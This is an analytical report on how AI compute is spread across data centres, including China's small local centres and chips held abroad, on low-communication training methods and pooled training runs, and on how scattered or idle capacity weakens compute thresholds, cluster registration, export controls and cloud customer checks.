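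National totals also depend on whether a chip is counted in the country where it is located or the country of the company using it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these are outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies use them over the internet. The remaining 1.8 million are about 9% of the world's 20 million, close to Epoch AI's figure for China. Including the chips abroad raises China's share to 14%.

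Chinese companies are likely to use more compute abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the largest ones to double their leased overseas data center capacity between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. This shows computing power becoming scattered more clearly than the local data centers inside China do. Export controls contribute to the shift by keeping the best chips out of China.

Some of the new large sites are in places that had little AI compute before. Epoch AI lists a data center at Nusajaya, in Malaysia, with 280,000 H100-equivalents by early 2026, more than three times as many as Horinger, but does not list a user for it. In the United Arab Emirates, a site for OpenAI was due to open with 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and reach 2 million in 2028. Compute may therefore spread to more countries while staying concentrated in very large data centers.

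### How much do China's small local centres hold?

China had about 60 intelligent computing centres in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). By June 2026 it had more than 500 in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to official figures cited by 赛格大道. Nobody has published a list showing each centre's size and backers, so the share held by small, locally backed centres has to be estimated.

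ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China included 650,000 Ascend 910C chips, but Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Adding the other 257,000 chips brings the total to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The table compares this total with three guesses about the small centres.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, locally backed centres in use | 300 | 400 | 450 |
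| Chips installed at each, on average | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Performance of each chip (H100 = 1) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 51,000 | 136,000 | 563,000 |
| Share of the 2 million in China | 3% | 7% | 28% |

A figure of 0.34 is right for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The middle case assumes that most centres in use are small, and its average of a thousand chips per centre is a rough guess. The table leaves out projects such as the one in Qingyang, which could hold 100,000 chips and would be among China's largest sites if filled.

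The average number of chips is the weakest assumption. Doubling it to 2,000 would double the middle estimate to 14%. The high case would require 1.1 million chips, or three-quarters of all the Ascend 910B and 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026. Local centres also buy other makes of chip, but large companies want Huawei's chips too, and Horinger alone had used 11% of the 910Cs.

Two other methods give similar or lower results. CAICT's count of card-hours implies a supply of about 434,000 chips. If they were all 910Bs, they would equal about 147,000 H100s, or 7% of the total. The count probably includes some commercial clouds and may miss centres that do not report.

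The other method starts from spending. Reuters found roughly 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) of state procurement for computing centres from 2023 to early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, including its buildings. At that price, the procurement would have paid for about 69,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 3% of the total. The true figure should be higher because Reuters' documents stop in 2025 and miss some companies that built for cities.

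The 400 small centres therefore seem most likely to hold 3% to 10% of China's AI compute, and a share above a quarter seems very unlikely. In the middle case, they would together hold less than twice as much compute as Horinger and about an eighth as much as Colossus 2. If 30% of their capacity were in use, the idle chips would amount to about 95,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Horinger has. The small centres hold less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

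Using China's official total would make the small centres' share even smaller. 赛格大道 reports 2,450 exaflops in June 2026, about three times the 788 exaflops of a year earlier. Tao (2025) says in *China's AI compute centers* that the earlier figure measured 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about half its 8-bit rate. If the newer figure uses the same measure, it equals about 2.5 million H100s, and the middle estimate of the small centres' share would be 5%. The official total may be higher because it includes chips that arrived after March, or capacity that centres have reported but not installed.

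The share of computing power in local centres is probably falling. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, nearly four times all the state procurement that Reuters found over more than two years. Their newer chips are also more powerful than those local centres bought in 2023 and 2024. A wave of larger local projects could reverse this, but only if the builders can get chips.

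### What the public data miss

A centre with a thousand chips needs about 1.5 megawatts of power for computing, judging by Horinger's ratio of power to chips. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, satellite pictures and its own earlier research, and can miss those under 100 megawatts. Local news might mention a small county centre, but in satellite pictures its roof would look much like that of any office building or small factory.

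| Source | Does a small local centre appear? |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chip sales | Its chips do, if one of the five tracked companies designed them |
| Epoch AI's chip ownership | Only as part of one total for all Chinese buyers |
| Epoch AI's large data centers | Almost never |
| SemiAnalysis' map of China | Only if it belongs to one of the 60-odd operators covered |
| China's official figures | Yes, but reports give only national totals |

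Idle local centres are missing from the data on sites, but most of their chips are included in the national totals, which count chips whether or not they are in use. An outsider can therefore estimate how many chips China has without knowing which counties have them or whether they are running.

Chips missing from the totals altogether are a larger problem. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's AI compute. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 452,000. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high figures is almost ten times the middle estimate for all the small local centres.

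Trade records hint at the routes. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs data can show that chips crossed a border, but not which building they went to. Some may have ended up in local centres, where they would be missing from both the ownership data and the list of sites.

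The amount of compute rented abroad is about as uncertain, with ChinaTalk estimating 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The buildings can be large and easy to see, but it is unclear who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

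## Can scattered data centers work together on advanced AI?

Scattered data centers can train a leading model together if they are large, have fast links between them and are controlled by one company. Independent owners have also trained models together over ordinary internet connections, but the largest such run described below used about a thousandth of the compute used to train a leading model. Small centers are better suited to generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning and to running finished models, because both need much less communication between sites.

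### Why one site is easier

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide training among groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text, calculating how each of the model's parameters should change to improve the predictions. The groups then average these changes, apply the average to every copy and begin the next batch. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times, and each time every group has to wait for the slowest one to finish before the changes can be averaged.

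Each exchange is about as big as the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. A link that carries 400 gigabits a second, the speed of one network port on a modern AI server, can send that in about 3 seconds. A link that carries 1 gigabit a second takes about 19 minutes.

If each step needed 5 seconds of computing, chips using the slower link would then wait 19 minutes, so they would be busy less than 0.5% of the time. A real exchange would take even longer, because the usual way of averaging moves roughly twice the model's size over each participant's link (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Inside a data center, engineers hide most of the delay by spreading the traffic over many links and sending some of it while the chips are still computing. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training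 over the internet scale?* (2025) that uploading over a home connection at 60 megabits a second would stretch the training of DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, to 5,000 years.

Working in lockstep also means that one broken chip can stop all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

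### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which lets each site train alone for up to several hundred steps at a time. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same model, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps and ends with a slightly different model, θₘ.
3. Each site sends the difference, θ − θₘ.
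4. The system averages the differences from all M sites: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
5. It subtracts that average from the shared model, adds some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result to every site.

For example, four sites might start with a parameter at 1.00 and move it to 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. The average difference is 0.07, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. DiLoCo may lower it further if earlier rounds also pushed it down.

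In the 70-billion-parameter example, 500 steps take 42 minutes. If the sites exchange data only once every 500 steps, the chips are busy 69% of the time instead of under 0.5%. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 shortens the exchange to under 5 minutes and keeps the chips busy 90% of the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues, which can avoid most of the remaining delay.

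Another successor, SparseLoCo, sends only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed at full precision. Each site keeps the changes it did not send and adds them to those of the next round.

These methods still leave sites waiting for each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes ordinary DiLoCo's exchanges as "brittle to stragglers and transient failures". In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the waiting by having a central program merge updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, after a short grace period. The program gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. In their simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centers, conventional training needed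 198 gigabits a second between sites to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84.

Copies of a model that train separately also diverge, and averaging them does not produce quite the same model as constant exchange between them would have. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a single site to reach the same quality, though this is a long extrapolation.

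Douillard, Rush and colleagues found a smaller loss. They used eight separate groups of chips to train models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, all much smaller than leading models. The two larger ones matched conventionally trained models on text. On images all three scored slightly lower, by 0.9 points out of 100 for the largest. The two findings may not conflict, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute usually changes such scores only modestly. In a separate test, a 2-billion-parameter model trained their way was at first slightly worse than a conventionally trained model of the same size, but was better once both had trained on fifty times more text.

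Compression has limits too. Using 4 bits per number raised the measured error of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, but using 2 bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, probably because it carries the unsent remainder forward. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated long-distance fibre and found that 1 bit was enough for a small language model early in training, while a tiny network trained to completion needed 5. Precision may therefore matter more towards the end of training, but Reddy did not test that stage on a language model.

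### One company with several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two situations that policy debates often confuse. In "distributed" training, one organisation links its own distant data centers, while in "decentralised" training, many parties contribute chips and nobody is in overall charge. A company's compute can therefore be dispersed across linked sites without being fragmented.

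Leading developers already train models across multiple data centers. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although neither company has disclosed how far apart its data centers were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. In the largest long-distance test it mentions, from May 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

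Google's public test over slower links used a much smaller model. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The run was about as fast as the same method in a single data center, and more than 20 times faster than conventional training over those links. Douillard and colleagues concede that the comparison is "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

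With enough bandwidth, a company may not need low-communication training. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity and all linked by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. In 100 days, it could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as the training of Grok 4, the largest known run when the study appeared in October 2025.

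The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. Each batch takes nearly 5 seconds to process, and the sites exchange updates after every batch. The exchange has to finish within 250 milliseconds to add no more than 5% to the training time. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Sending the updates takes about another 190 milliseconds if the links between neighbouring sites carry 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

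Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power. A long network adds points of failure, and the fibre needs permits in many states. Future training methods might also need more communication than today's. At 10 gigawatts and above, Epoch expects companies to use several sites because few places can supply so much electricity. The smallest site in the study has 300 megawatts, about 200 times the power of a thousand-chip Chinese centre.

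### Many owners, one model

Pooled runs are much smaller. The compute figures below assume six operations per parameter for each token of training text, a common rule of thumb.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Participants | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14, with 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors | 2.9 × 10²³ |
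| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest pooled run up to March 2026. Anyone with suitable machines could join, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. Participants had connections of 500 megabits a second down and 110 up. They trained alone for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, which trained a smaller model but compressed its updates less.

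The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several tests of common sense. Matching a model from 2023 shows that pooling works at this size, but it leaves the pooled model years behind the leaders. A checkpoint from another pooled run, Consilience, scored 24.2% on MMLU when Lidin and colleagues tested it, no better than guessing among four answers.

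Each Covenant participant had to hold the whole model. Avraham and colleagues wanted to use machines too small for that, so they split Pluralis-8B into seven stages and gave each machine one. Text passes through the stages in order, and the results cross the internet for every small batch. They compressed that traffic about a hundredfold. Per unit of computing power, the pooled machines processed 63% as much text as a conventional H100 cluster would have.

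Neither project was fully decentralised in the sense Kryś and colleagues use. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored contributions and chose which to include. In Pluralis-8B, the operator of the admission server could shut out a machine by declining to renew its credentials.

The computation used in pooled training runs grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI calculates that pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but it doubts that the pools can find enough chips. It estimates how far they could grow by comparing them with two other networks. The smaller is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins on as many as 280,000 GPUs. A pool with that much computing power could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. The larger is the Bitcoin network,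 with $30 billion of equipment. These comparisons imply that pooled runs could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but Epoch AI does not expect them to catch up with leading models this decade.

The two 2026 runs support the more cautious view. Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used less than either. Kryś and colleagues also point out that large companies can adopt any technique the pools invent and use it on far more chips.

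### What could subsidised leftovers add?

Covenant-72B's participants had roughly 135 B200 chips at a time, equal in peak performance to about 340 H100s. A Chinese local centre with a thousand Ascend 910B chips has the same peak performance on paper. If it had the engineers, such a centre could attempt a model of that size alone. Pooling chips is worthwhile only for larger models, which need dozens or hundreds of centres.

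Mixing different chips is less of an obstacle between sites than within one. With DiLoCo, the sites exchange only numbers, so in principle each can use its own hardware and software. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, and the slowest groups of chips ran 18% behind the fastest. When the system waited for every group, it spent 84% of the time on useful work. Merging the results of whichever groups were ready after the grace period raised this to 100%, with similar quality. Without the grace period, the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7.

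Google designs both kinds of TPU and the software for them. To pool Nvidia and Huawei chips, engineers would have to write and tune the same model for each, work that local centres already struggle to do.

Memory is a problem mainly for home computers and very old chips. Covenant-72B fitted on machines with eight B200s, so a centre with hundreds of chips should have enough memory for a model that size. The links between cities don't have to be fast. At 4 bits per number, an update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 7 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second. Poor wiring inside a centre is harder to work around, because its chips still have to exchange results constantly.

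Unreliable centres would slow a training run but not necessarily stop it. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. When split into eight decoupled groups, the chips did useful work 88% of the time. The figure for conventional training was 58% if the system could carry on with fewer chips after a failure, and 27%, the figure Douillard uses for comparison, if it could not.

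It is less certain how often machines can be absent before a training run suffers. In Avraham and colleagues' tests on a billion-parameter model, quality fell only when fewer than about 85% of machines joined the averaging. Reddy found that missing 10% of rounds raised a tiny network's final error by 2.4%, and that long outages did more harm than short ones once sites missed more than a fifth of the rounds. Corrupted data is more dangerous than missing data. In Reddy's one test on a language model, flipping one in a million of the bits that set the scale of each block of numbers ruined the run. Everything a poorly run centre sent would therefore need checking.

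Low-communication training could also use chips that are available only at certain hours. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and doubled the number for part of the run to simulate using spare capacity at night. The same amount of training finished 25% sooner, while conventional training gained nothing from the extra chips. Douillard writes that the method can turn "stranded resources into useful capacity". Google owned the chips, so it did not have to persuade another owner to take part.

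Rough arithmetic gives a ceiling for China's small local centres. If they have 95,000 H100-equivalents idle, as estimated earlier, and all of these ran at 40% of peak for 100 days, the total would be

95,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

slightly more than Grok 4's training run. Training at 16-bit precision would halve this. Reaching 20% of peak instead of 40%, as on Nvidia's own clusters, would halve it again. Epoch AI's estimate of the quality lost as sites are added implies dividing by about three for 400 sites. What remains is worth about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's total but a hundred times Covenant-72B's.

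Even that assumes 400 owners cooperate and every idle chip stays free for 100 days. China's planned network for selling surplus compute might make that cooperation easier. But an organiser with enough authority to command all those centres could probably instead use Huawei's campus at Horinger, which has nearly as much computing power in one place.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

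So far this has all concerned pretraining, the initial bulk training on text. Other stages of AI work need less coordination.

| Work | What sites exchange | How often | What a small centre can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional pretraining | Changes to every parameter | Every few seconds | Very little |
| Low-communication pretraining | The same changes, usually compressed | Every 20 to 40 minutes in the larger pooled runs | Train one copy among many |
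| Reinforcement learning | New versions of the model go out, written attempts come back | Every few training steps | Write the attempts |
| Inference | Nothing, if each site holds the whole model | Never | Answer requests |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. The data centers that generate the attempts don't need to communicate with each other. They can use a model two to five training steps out of date, so they can keep working while a new version downloads. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that download takes about 9 minutes at 1 gigabit a second.

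INTELLECT-2 was the largest pooled run of this kind that Epoch AI knew of in December 2025. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a model of that size. They used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training, so about 80% of the work could be scattered. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the resulting model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though pooling may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a centralised cluster.

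Reinforcement learning may give scattered centres their best chance to contribute to advanced models. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large future training run to go into producing the model's attempts at tasks and generating artificial training data, both of which are easier to divide among centres than pretraining. A developer with its own training cluster could rent small centres for this work, and each centre would only need to run the current model reliably.

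Inference is the easiest work to spread across sites, because each request is independent and any site with a full copy of the model can answer it. This advantage disappears if the model is too big for one site. Most language models write one token at a time, and each token has to pass through the whole model. If the model were split among three cities, with a 30-millisecond delay on each of three links, the network would add 90 milliseconds per token, or nearly a minute for a 600-token answer.

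Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, avoid most of this delay by using a different kind of model that refines a whole passage on each trip across the network. They tested the serving system on three machines over the public internet, with models of up to 75.8 billion parameters. The models they trained to write text were far smaller, so the quality of a large one is unknown. A centre that can hold an ordinary model on its own machines needs customers but not a system like this.

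## Which governance proposals are weakened by idle or scattered capacity?

Scattered chips most weaken proposals that depend on finding every cluster, and idle chips most weaken international limits on AI development. Rules about who may buy chips and rules for a few well-known companies are weakened less. The falling amount of compute needed to train a capable model has already weakened compute thresholds more than scattering has.

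### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties.

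California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish information about new models, report safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect that the way California applies the law will influence rules elsewhere.

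Thresholds work only if compute can be measured and is recorded honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU's law nor the 2023 American executive order set up an independent technical way to check developers' figures.

Idle chips do not affect thresholds based on the total computation used to train a model, because they add nothing to that total. They matter when a rule uses the size of a cluster as a stand-in for training. The executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also required owners to report any cluster in a single data center that had fast internal links and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. An owner with 50,000 idle H100s in one such data center would have had to report them, while an owner training one model on 30,000 H100s at each of two sites would not have.

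The European and Californian thresholds count operations wherever they happen. A company that trains a model at five of its own sites can add up the operations logged at each. Scattering makes the run slightly more likely to cross a threshold, because it wastes some computation. On Epoch AI's estimate for eight sites, matching a single-site run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers who want to avoid the rules are harder to deal with. Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one training run among several cloud companies, much as a bank customer might split a deposit to stay below a reporting limit. If four companies each host a quarter of a 2 × 10²⁵ run, each sees computation equal to only half the European threshold. Investigators might notice the traffic between the parts, but only if the cloud companies share information. Kryś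 and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

For now, scattering threatens the enforcement of compute thresholds more than their coverage. The largest pooled run described earlier, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. Regulators are familiar with the companies that already train far larger models across several sites.

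### Why leading models fall below the line anyway

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. These included some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN, a user of the online forum LessWrong, adds in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Another user replied that the statement does not rule out the largest models having used more.

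SB 53 requires developers to publish a report for each new "frontier model", but a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations does not count as one. Anthropic is still covered as a company if any of its models has exceeded that threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of these models, though McCandlish's statement is not enough to confirm that.

Fixed compute thresholds become less effective as training methods improve, whether or not chips are scattered. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, so a fixed threshold between those figures would cover the first model but miss an equally capable successor. The EU can change its threshold but has no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation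 by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. That advice made sense while leading developers kept using more compute, but raising the threshold now would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

More efficient training and scattered capacity each worsen the governance problem that the other creates. A local centre with a thousand Ascend 910B chips could perform at most about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. More than 40 such centres would have to cooperate to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only five to reach 10²⁵. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls tenfold, someone trying to build one in secret would need the cooperation of far fewer owners.

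backslashN sees bad news here for most proposed international agreements. One of them, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As backslashN describes it, the plan would let developers publish better training methods because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the sooner an unmonitored cluster will do.

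Regulators could measure the model instead of the compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) responds for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would apply equally to a model trained at one site or at fifty. But measuring loss requires access to the model, so the limit would not help regulators find a developer in hiding.

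### Registering and inspecting clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published by Scher and colleagues in 2025, is the strictest registration proposal. It would ban initial training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² FLOP upwards. Owners would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own.

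*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) focuses on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some rely on security features inside the chips or on devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Methods that rely on people may work better against a scattered project, because more sites need more staff, any of whom could report it.

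Scattering chips should weaken registration more than thresholds, because registration depends on finding the chips. China's local centres are less of a problem than their number suggests. A thousand Ascend 910B chips equal about 340 H100s, more than twenty times the treaty's limit, so every centre of that size would have to register. Satellites would miss most of these centres, but the cities that paid for them published tenders and publicised the openings because officials wanted the credit. Subsidies have therefore created more sites to inspect, but not secret ones. Chips that a failed centre sells off in lots of eight or sixteen would be much harder to find.

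A scattered project can also be easier to find by chance. If inspectors visit 20 of 400 registered centres each month, chosen at random, they have a 5% chance of visiting a centre that hosts a secret run. If the organisers spread the run over 50 centres, the inspectors have about a 94% chance of visiting at least one of them.

The inspectors could still mistake one centre's share of a large run for a small training job that the treaty allows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Accuracy falls when several companies host parts of one run, and nobody has systematically tested such software against deliberate disguise.

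Inspectors could also miss an undeclared data center while its chips are switched off. Infrared cameras can find a running data center by its heat, and a power company can notice its demand for electricity, but a building full of switched-off chips gives neither sign.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a determined developer could train large models on clusters too small to need registering, so regulators would need other safeguards as well. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from governance entirely, partly to protect privacy. A government that worries only about the largest training runs can overlook some small clusters, but the draft treaty sets its limit so low that a few overlooked clusters could exceed it.

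### Export controls and location checks

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls work because a few companies design and make nearly all such chips, so officials can stop a sale before the chips are dispersed. The rules set limits based on chip performance, and those limits have changed with American policy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case.

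A rule requiring location verification for exported chips was still a proposal in early December 2026. It is part of the Chip Security bill, one of three bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The others are the MATCH bill, which deals with chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch bill, which would give Congress a say over chip exports.

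A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If an exporter declared that a chip was in Kuala Lumpur but it was in Beijing, its replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take more than 40 milliseconds.

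Each chip responds individually, so it makes no difference how widely owners have scattered them. Idle chips are a bigger problem because a chip without power cannot respond. If a country had 100,000 registered chips and owners had switched off 5,000 of them, 200 smuggled chips could go unnoticed among those that did not respond. Requiring owners to switch on every chip once a month would narrow the gap, but they would have to connect machines that nobody is using.

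Export controls do little about chips already in the country. The idle chips in China's small local centres could soften a total ban only slightly, since they amount to about 5% of the country's AI compute. Companies short of chips already avoid using them, which suggests they are a poor substitute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several assumptions that the controls rely on but cannot verify, such as that buyers will not pass chips on through third countries, rent equivalent chips over the internet, or combine many weaker ones. Low-communication training makes it easier to combine weaker chips across sites. Chinese companies already rent a lot of compute abroad. Amodei wants to block such remote access as well as sales, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

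Kryś and colleagues expect scattering to make detection harder, but they think export controls will stay relevant because new training methods change where developers can put their chips without reducing how many they need. They suggest that the controls focus more on memory speed and on the links between chips inside a server, which matter for training however far apart the servers are. The evidence on pooled runs supports their view, since those runs remain small mainly for lack of chips.

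### Customer checks by cloud providers

Several proposals would require companies that rent out chips to vet their customers, much as banks must establish who their customers are and where their money comes from. A provider would record the customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose, and refuse service or alert the authorities if something looked wrong. The 2023 executive order called for American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, but that policy ended with the order.

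Providers already hold much of the information they would need, because they bill by the hour. On the assumptions used earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3.5 million hours on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would count each customer's hours and raise warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. With a warning at one-tenth of the threshold, a customer who divided a 10²⁵ FLOP run equally among five providers would trigger warnings at all five, though no provider would see the threshold crossed. Someone would still have to notice that the five warnings concerned the same customer.

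Software that classifies workloads could help, but it would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs, 1,000 of which are large training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each group. It would flag 950 large training runs and 4,950 other jobs.

Customer checks rely on the ability to deny people access to computing power, and they work best when there are few sellers. Scattered ownership therefore weakens them considerably, and idle capacity weakens them further by giving sellers a reason to accept more customers. A city-backed centre with 30% of its chips in use and a loan to repay has a strong reason not to examine its customers closely. Shell companies and sublets would make any checks it did run less reliable.

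A few large companies own most of the world's AI compute, and some leading developers rent from them. Checks by these companies on their customers would still cover much of frontier AI development, though not what the companies do with their own chips. Kryś and colleagues worry less about the limits of such checks than about slow progress in introducing them.

### Slowing down the leading companies

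*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), outlines a law for frontier companies but rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Under the plan, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

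The "speed limit" in Amodei's plan is meant to stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

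Most of this barely depends on where chips are or whether they are busy. For example, an evaluator inside a company can ask for logs from all the company's sites. In September Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. By November Amodei preferred to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to Parekh (2026), *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. A capability threshold also avoids the problem of models needing less and less compute.

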